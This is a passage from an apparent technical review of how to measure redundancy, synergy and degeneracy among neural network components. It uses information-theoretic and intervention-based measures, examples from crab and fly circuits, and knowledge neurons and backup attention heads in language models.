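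They also describe the core as causally necessary for tasks that require integration. They are more careful in their guidelines, where they warn that synergy in observed data differs from synergy under intervention. They recommend testing a second redundancy measure from a different family, trying another time lag, comparing the results with suitably shuffled data, and confirming that the method gives the right answer for known gates. One of these gates is the pair of independent bits, for which MMI gives the wrong answer. They also note that the study analysed only pairs. If the target is the parity of three independent bits, no pair carries any information about it, so a pairwise score would miss the synergy.

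These checks would improve the labels, but an experiment must also distinguish synergy from importance. A researcher could choose heads from the same layer that have similar output sizes and cause similar damage when ablated alone, then ablate them in pairs. The interaction should be negative for pairs whose heads must work together and positive for pairs whose heads can compensate for each other. If the information scores didn't predict this difference among matched heads, they would be measuring importance instead of synergy.

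The scores should also use a task-related target and retain some of each head's content. One option is to measure how far each head's output points towards the right answer, then decompose the information that two heads' measurements carry about that answer. Any redundancy between the heads would then concern something the experimenter can test.

### Pairwise scores that cannot show synergy

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, treats heads as players in a cooperative game. For each of 500 maths problems, the study recorded the positions to which each head attended most strongly. It then assigned each pair of heads the value

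H₁ + H₂ − H₁₂,

where the first two terms are the entropies of the heads' recorded positions and the third is their joint entropy. This is the mutual information between the two heads. It can't be negative, so positive values for every pair are not a discovery about transformers. It also involves no target, so it can't distinguish shared information that the model uses from shared information that it ignores.

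The number of problems seems to have limited the values as well. Nearly every pair of heads in the first layer of BERT, an early language model, scored about 6.215 nats, which is the natural logarithm of 500, the number of problems. We would expect this if each problem produced a different sequence of positions, because each head's record would then identify the problem and any two heads would look like perfect copies. The study also reports negative values for every group of three heads and interprets them as redundancy, but the same limit would make groups of three look redundant.

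Bouchaffra then removed heads from GPT-2, scoring each head by its own entropy plus half the sum of its pair values. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal, although random removal sometimes did better at removals of 12% or less. This rule keeps the heads that share the most information with others, which are the heads someone would remove first to eliminate duplicates. Its success therefore isn't evidence that the pair values identify heads that can be removed with little harm.

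### Decomposing the effects of interventions

Another approach is to decompose the effects of interventions from the start. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (Jansma, 2025) keeps the lattice of PID but replaces mutual information with causal power. The causal power of a set of variables is the largest change in the average output that setting them can produce. The redundant power of two variables is the smaller of their separate powers, and the unique and synergistic parts follow as they do in PID.

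Take an OR gate whose two inputs are independent and each equal 1 with probability p. Setting the first input to 1 makes the output 1. Setting it to 0 leaves the output equal to the second input, which averages p. The first input therefore has a causal power of 1 − p, and so does the second. Setting both can move the output all the way from 0 to 1, so their joint power is 1. This gives

redundant = 1 − p

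unique = 0 for each input

synergistic = 1 − (1 − p) = p.

If the inputs are on 10% of the time, 0.9 of the power is redundant and 0.1 is synergistic, because switching on either input usually turns the output on. If they are on 90% of the time, the shares reverse, because turning the output off usually requires switching off both. The gate is the same in both cases, so the labels depend on how often the inputs are on as well as on the gate.

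By contrast, under MMI, 40% of the observed information for the same gate is redundant when the inputs are on 10% of the time, and 42% when they are on 90% of the time. No nonnegative PID measure can give a larger share. The inputs are independent, so observing an input and setting it have the same consequences. The two approaches differ because the information approach measures the reduction in uncertainty, while the intervention approach measures the size of a change.

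In the earlier example, two neurons carry identical copies, but the readout uses only one of them. The observed information is entirely redundant, but all the causal power is unique to the neuron the readout uses. Because the two neurons' recordings are identical, no calculation from the recordings alone could identify that neuron.

This example supports Jansma's criticism of *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* (Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán, 2024), which uses the word "causality" for information that past observations provide about the future. The paper avoids interventions because they can be expensive and can push a system out of its natural state. Expense is a minor concern for most networks that run on a computer, but the second concern does apply to them, as the extreme doses from zero and mean ablation showed.

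Jansma's definition of redundancy has the same flaw as MMI, because it compares the sizes of two effects without checking whether they are the same effect. Suppose the output is the sum of two independent inputs, each 0 or 1. Each input has a power of 1, and the two together have a power of 2. The decomposition gives 1 unit of redundancy, 1 unit of synergy and no unique component, although the inputs contribute separately and don't interact. Jansma notes that the MMI approach has been criticized and that other definitions could replace it. Reporting the separate and joint effects alongside the decomposition would reveal such cases.

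The paper also applies the method to a small language model that rates the sentiment of text. Each intervention added words to a phrase such as "this movie is", and the outcome was the change in the model's positivity score. For "horribly bad", the effect was strongly negative and redundant, since either word signals a poor review. For "really bad", the effect was unique to "bad". "Not bad" produced strong positive synergy, along with some negative redundancy because the model treated each word as negative on its own. These patterns matched expectations and held across 25 opening phrases.

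These interventions changed words in the input, so they don't show which heads or neurons combined the words. The same calculation would work for components if a researcher set their activations instead, but Jansma puts the practical limit at about five variables, because the number of parts grows as fast as it does in PID. To apply the method to the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a researcher would have to merge them into a handful of groups and would learn nothing about redundancy within each group.

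## Using degeneracy, a concept from neuroscience, to compare components

Joint ablation can show that two components substitute for each other on one task, but they may behave differently on other inputs. Neuroscientists call this relationship degeneracy, which Edelman and Gally (2001) define as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or produce the same output.

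Biologists often reserve the word "redundancy" for identical copies, which behave alike in every condition. In the sense defined earlier, duplicates and degenerate components are both redundant about the target they share, but degenerate components differ from one another in what else they do.

*Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (2020) notes that degeneracy can explain why two brain injuries together sometimes cause a larger deficit than the sum of their separate effects. In a neural network, this would be a positive interaction between components. Duplicate components can also produce a positive interaction, so distinguishing degeneracy from duplication takes another kind of experiment.

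### Two ways to start the same rhythm

The gastric mill circuit is a small group of neurons that rhythmically moves the teeth inside a crab's stomach to grind food. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (Paclet and Duprat, 2026) describes an experiment on this circuit by Powell and colleagues (2021). An experimenter can start the rhythm by stimulating a neuron that projects into the circuit or by applying a peptide, a small molecule that acts as a chemical signal. The two rhythms are similar but involve different neurons and mechanisms.

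Powell and colleagues then applied a hormone, and the two rhythms responded differently. By controlling the conductance artificially, they showed that the hormone acted on the same electrical current in the same neuron in both cases. The different responses therefore had to come from the mechanisms that generated the rhythms. A signal from a sensory nerve had similar effects on both rhythms.

The two mechanisms responded differently to the hormone, so they can't be duplicates. Testing only the sensory signal would have given the researchers no reason to suspect a difference. Agreement on any number of tests can't prove that two components are duplicates, because they might respond differently on the next test.

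### Testing components on tasks that did not select them

Suppose one neuron responds to people's names and another responds to any capitalised word in the middle of a sentence. A later layer detects a name if either neuron is active. In sentences where the only capitalised mid-sentence words are people's names, the layer still detects them if either neuron is removed, but not if both are. In "She took the train to Paris", only the capital-letter neuron responds, so the output changes only if that neuron is removed. An experimenter who tested only the first kind of sentence would conclude that the neurons are backups for each other and miss the difference between them.

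Paclet and Duprat turn this point into a practical test. The researcher must find several solutions that produce the same behaviour, work out how each is organised, and then try them in contexts for which they were not selected. Their paper is conceptual, with no new measurements, but it shows how easily a study can miss the last step. Prinz and colleagues (2004) simulated about twenty million versions of another crab circuit and found that about 2% produced a realistic rhythm, with very different connection strengths. They ran each version in only one condition, so the results can't show whether the successful versions would respond to a disturbance in the same way.

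A difference in structure is not enough by itself to classify two components as degenerate. Two attention heads almost never have exactly the same weights, so nearly every pair of substitutes in a language model would qualify. Small differences in weights also produce small differences in output on nearly any input. The researcher therefore needs to show that two components differ by more than repeated measurements of the same component do, and that the difference matters for some task.

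The answer also depends on which output is measured. Paclet and Duprat discuss a simulated spinal circuit of 12 neurons that controls an elbow. Without feedback from the tendon sensors, the arm could still move smoothly, though more slowly and over a smaller range, but the three-burst pattern of muscle activity typical of fast movements never appeared. Someone who measured only smoothness would conclude that the circuit doesn't need tendon feedback, and would miss its effect on muscle activity. Measuring only the logit difference between two names could similarly hide a difference between heads.

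Whether two components are duplicates also depends on what counts as part of a component. Two neurons with identical activations but different outgoing weights are duplicates if a component is only the neuron, but not if it also includes those weights.

### Measuring redundancy and degeneracy under injected noise

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999) proposed numerical measures of both properties. For n elements and an output O, their redundancy is

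R = Σ I(Xᵢ; O) − I(all; O),

the information that the single elements carry about the output, added up, minus the information in the whole set. Their degeneracy is

D = Σₖ [average I(k elements; O) − (k/n) × I(all; O)],

where k runs from 1 to n and the average covers every group of k elements. If four elements contributed equally and independently, any two would carry half the total information, and D would be zero. D is positive when smaller groups tend to carry more than their proportional share.

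To measure the information in these formulas, the experimenter injects random noise into one group of elements, holds the others constant, and measures how much knowing the noise helps predict the output. In passive recordings, a group and the output can be correlated because the group affects the output, because the output feeds back to the group, or because something else drives both. Injecting noise is an intervention that isolates the group's own effect, so these measures are closer to ablation than to a partial information decomposition of recordings.

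The table compares recordings with injected noise for two-neuron codes. In the first two codes, both neurons normally hold the same random sign, +1 or −1. The noise replaces a neuron's value with an independent random one.

| Code | R and D from recordings, in bits | R and D with injected noise, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies, readout uses only the first | 1 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Two copies, summed | 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.25 |
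| Exclusive-or of two bits | −1 and −0.5 | 1 and 0.5 |

The first row shows the advantage of intervening, because noise in the unused copy has no effect on the output. For the summed copies, noise in either neuron alone carries 1 bit of information about the sum. Independent noise in both gives a sum of −2, 0 or +2 with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, which has an entropy of 1.5 bits, so R is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5.

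The exclusive-or result is wrong for our purpose. When one bit stays constant, the output always matches the other bit or is always its opposite. Each neuron therefore appears to control the output fully by itself, and a code that needs both neurons gets a higher redundancy score than two summed copies. If both bits vary at random instead, R returns to −1.

The amount of background variation can even change the sign of R, and therefore the conclusion. R is 0.43 if the bit that should stay constant flips 5% of the time, but −0.62 if it flips 25% of the time. Paclet and Duprat recommend some background noise because estimates of information can grow without limit when the output is an exact function of the perturbed group. They also advise reporting the amount of noise and keeping it the same across comparisons.

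### Why a high degeneracy score does not rule out copies

For two components, D is always half of R, so the measure can't distinguish degeneracy from duplication in a pair. Larger groups are needed, but they don't solve the problem. The next table uses recordings of independent random bits a, b and c. The target for each row is all the bits that appear in that row.

| What the neurons hold | R | D | D/R |
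|---|---|---|---|
| Three neurons, each with (a, b) | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Three neurons with (a, b), (b, c) and (a, c) | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Four neurons with a, a, b and b | 2 | 1.67 | 0.83 |

The first row contains exact copies. In the second, any two neurons share one bit, but each also holds a bit that the other lacks, which is closer to what biologists mean by degeneracy. Both rows have the same D. Dividing D by R distinguishes them, but then the last row, which contains two pairs of exact copies, scores highest.

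Duplicates don't always have low degeneracy under the formula, although Paclet and Duprat describe them that way and report that Tononi and colleagues found low degeneracy in a fully interconnected network whose units all affected the output in the same way. For exact copies in recordings, D equals (n − 1)/2 times the total information, the highest value possible for that total, because no group can carry more information than the whole set. Copies can score low only if they carry little information in total. The same problem arises with injected noise whenever each copy controls the output about as well as all of them do together.

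### Cost and behaviour in larger networks

The formula for D also quickly becomes impractical as the number of components grows, because it averages over every possible group. Ten components form 1,023 groups, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10⁴³. Sampling some groups of each size would reduce the number of experiments, but the researcher would still have to estimate the information in very large groups.

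Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, tested the measure on simulated gene networks in which each node is on or off. Their main experiments used ten nodes and 1,000 time steps. When they tried 100 nodes with the same number of steps, the entropy estimates stopped rising once they perturbed more than about 20 nodes. An entropy estimate from 1,000 observations cannot exceed about ten bits, and visiting every state of 100 nodes once would take about 10³⁰ steps.

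Cutting connections in the small networks at first raised the degeneracy score, although it should have destroyed the alternative routes to the output. Kocaoglu and Alexander suspected that the cause was the isolated nodes, whose activity never changed. When they gave every node a 5% chance of flipping, cutting connections lowered the score as expected. Inactive neurons could make an artificial network's score misleading for the same reason.

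Some individual networks had negative scores for particular groups, which Kocaoglu and Alexander found hard to interpret. Synergy may be one cause, since their random networks included exclusive-or gates. Like co-information, R measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy.

Paclet and Duprat suggest making the calculation feasible by merging about 50 parameters into a few blocks, such as one for each sensory pathway. But merging hides any redundancy inside a block, and moving the block boundaries changes the score even though the circuit is the same.

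### Degenerate knowledge neurons in language models

In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) applied the idea of degeneracy to facts stored in language models. They began with knowledge neurons, MLP neurons that contribute strongly to the right answer to a factual question, such as what the capital of Tanzania is. They estimated each neuron's contribution by adding up the slope of the answer's probability as they raised the neuron from a baseline to its actual value. They then searched for pairs where suppressing either neuron alone hardly changed the probability but suppressing both lowered it sharply.

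They called these neurons degenerate instead of redundant because each may also help store other facts, so deleting one neuron could leave the first fact intact but damage another. This is the right distinction, but they searched for pairs using one fact at a time, so two exact duplicates would also have qualified.

In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) extended the search from pairs to groups of any size in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b. They defined the distance between neurons in adjacent layers as one divided by the size of the weight connecting them, so that strongly connected neurons were close together. They formed clusters by gradually raising the maximum distance at which neurons could join. They kept a cluster if it stayed the same over a wide range of distances and the model gave the right answer a high enough probability when that cluster was active.

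To test the clusters for a fact, the researchers suppressed every possible combination of them and measured the relative fall in the answer's probability. In GPT-2, suppressing some but not all of the clusters lowered the probability by an average of 9.3%, while suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.6%. In a representative case with four clusters, the falls were 12% for some and 92% for all. Clusters from K-means, a standard grouping method, showed a much smaller difference, with average falls of 34.4% and 38.9%. Suppressing both neurons in the pairs from the 2023 method lowered the probability by only 0.9% in GPT-2.

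These results are good evidence that the model can often answer as long as one of the clusters remains. The contrast is partly due to how the researchers selected clusters, since they kept only those that could support the answer. More importantly, every measurement concerns the fact used to define the clusters, and clusters that were exact copies of each other would give the same result.

The researchers also tested the model on garbled questions, with characters added, replaced or deleted. Suppressing the degenerate neurons made the model's answers more sensitive to these errors than suppressing random neurons did. Doubling the degenerate neurons' values let the model correctly answer some garbled questions it had got wrong. Garbled questions were a new context, but the researchers suppressed or strengthened all the clusters for a fact together, so the results don't show whether one cluster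 handled errors better than another.

A direct test would be to suppress each cluster separately and measure the effect on many other facts. The 2023 study measured how suppressing knowledge neurons affected a randomly chosen fact of another type, to check how precisely it had located them. Taking that measurement for each cluster would show whether clusters that support the same fact differ in which other facts they support.

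### Substitutes in a simulated fly

Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (*ApproxBrain*, 2026) simulated a fly's nervous system from maps of its connections to look for alternative sets of neurons that could each perform a task. They started from a known walking circuit of 148 neurons, including three interneurons, which connect other neurons. Removing any one of the three made the circuit fail. Neurons of the same type on the other side of the body could not replace them, so type was a poor predictor of whether one neuron could replace another.

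Neuron 86 was a partial substitute for one of the three interneurons. Without that interneuron, the average loss on a walking score from 0 to 1 was 0.912. With neuron 86 in its place, the loss was 0.078. Neuron 86 counts as a substitute if the researcher accepts a loss of 0.10, but not if the limit is 0.05. Any claim that two components do the same job needs a stated tolerance.

The researchers also changed the task. The best circuits they found for two tasks contained 155 and 149 neurons, and shared only 3 of the 11 neurons that the search was free to remove. The search doesn't guarantee the smallest circuit, so a better one might share more. The comparison shows that the useful neurons differ between tasks, but not that two neurons that can substitute for each other on one task behave differently on another. To show that, someone would have to repeat the swap of neuron 86 and the interneuron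 it replaced, using the second task.

### Degeneracy of parameters

Machine learning researchers also use "degeneracy" to mean that a network's weights can change without changing its output. For example, the output stays the same if you double the incoming weights and bias of a neuron with a rectifier (ReLU) and halve its outgoing weights. This is possible even when there is only one neuron and nothing could replace it.

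Two summed copies also create this kind of freedom, because lowering one copy's outgoing weight and raising the other's by the same amount leaves their sum unchanged. But copies are only one possible source of free directions in the weights, so finding such directions is not evidence that copies exist.

Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, measure how many directions in weight space a network needs to keep its behaviour. They use the matrix of second derivatives of the change in output to find the directions in which small changes to the weights alter the outputs most. They then keep only the leading k directions of the trained solution and find the smallest k that restores performance to a chosen level. They call this number the behavioral recovery rank.

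In one experiment, small student networks of different widths learned to imitate a fixed teacher network. Each extra neuron added 21 weights. The rank grew by 10.8 directions per added neuron until the student reached the teacher's width, and by only 1.7 after that. Most of the weights added beyond that width were therefore unnecessary for the learned behaviour, at least at moderate accuracy.

Three pruning methods, which remove individual weights or whole neurons, missed most of this freedom. The number of weights they had to keep grew as the student became wider. Matveev and colleagues suggest that each free direction mixes many weights and neurons, so removing them one at a time can't exploit the freedom. They tested only these three methods and did not retrain the networks after pruning, though retraining might have let them remove more. On handwritten digits, the rank kept growing roughly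 in proportion to the number of weights, so the levelling-off may depend on the task being simple for the network.

The result shows that a network may have far more weights than it needs even if every neuron looks necessary in an ablation study. It doesn't show which neurons hold the same feature, because the measure doesn't capture what any neuron represents.

Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning developed by Sumio Watanabe, uses "degeneracy" differently. There it describes how slowly the volume of parameter settings with excess loss below ε shrinks as ε approaches zero. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this volume is proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient, so a smaller λ means more degeneracy. For a single weight w, a loss of w² gives λ = ½ and a loss of w⁴ gives λ = ¼. The second derivative of w⁴ is zero at w = 0, so a method based only on second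 derivatives would treat w as completely free there, even though the learning coefficient shows that it is still constrained. Neither second derivatives nor the learning coefficient can identify components that can replace each other.

Researchers also use "degeneracy" to describe differences between separately trained networks. Paclet and Duprat describe work by Huang and colleagues (2025) that compares such networks by their weights, activity and errors on unfamiliar inputs. The comparison of errors resembles a cross-task test, but it compares whole networks rather than components within one network.

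### A cross-task test for backup heads

GPT-2 small's name movers and backup heads are good candidates for the test, because ablating both groups harms name completion much more than ablating either one. To find out whether the groups are duplicates or degenerate, a researcher could repeat the same ablations on text that wasn't used to choose the groups, such as ordinary web pages, shopping lists, or computer code with repeated variable names.

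The most direct comparison on each kind of text is between the model without the name movers and the model without the backups. If the groups were fully interchangeable, the two damaged models would make the same predictions on every input. The researcher could measure their disagreement with KL divergence and compare it with the disagreement between two ablations of the same group that use different replacement values. Using the whole set of predictions would also catch effects unrelated to names.

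The damage on a new task should be read together with the damage from removing both groups:

| Damage without A | Damage without B | Damage without both | Interpretation on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Large | A and B still substitute for each other |
| Large | Small | Large | A does something that B cannot replace |
| Large | Large | Large | Neither can replace the other |
| Small | Small | Small | The task hardly uses either group, so it is uninformative |

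The result in either middle row would be evidence of degeneracy if the heads also substitute for each other on name completion. With the result in the first row, the two damaged models could still make different predictions, so comparing them directly is still useful. A size-matched control would help check that the damage comes from losing what the heads contribute.

Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads also copy names on other kinds of text when nothing is missing, so these heads probably have a regular function of their own. This evidence is indirect because it does not show whether the name movers could perform that function equally well. It is unclear whether anyone has run the full comparison.

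### What degeneracy adds to joint ablation

Joint ablation finds components that substitute for each other, and the concept of degeneracy gives a reason to repeat it on other tasks. The extra experiments use the same ablations and take little more work than the first set. The formulas of Tononi and colleagues are much less useful, because they take a lot of computation, depend on the background activity, and can give the same score to copies and to partly overlapping components.

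The distinction matters most when someone wants to edit a network or rely on a backup. Removing two duplicates that serve only one behaviour removes only that behaviour, but removing two degenerate components can also damage other behaviours, a different one for each component. A degenerate backup that works on the inputs used to find it may also fail on new inputs, because it responds to a different property than the component it replaces.

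Two groups of neurons that store the same fact may each store other facts too. This doesn't show that the layer is compressed, and neither does the presence of polysemantic neurons.
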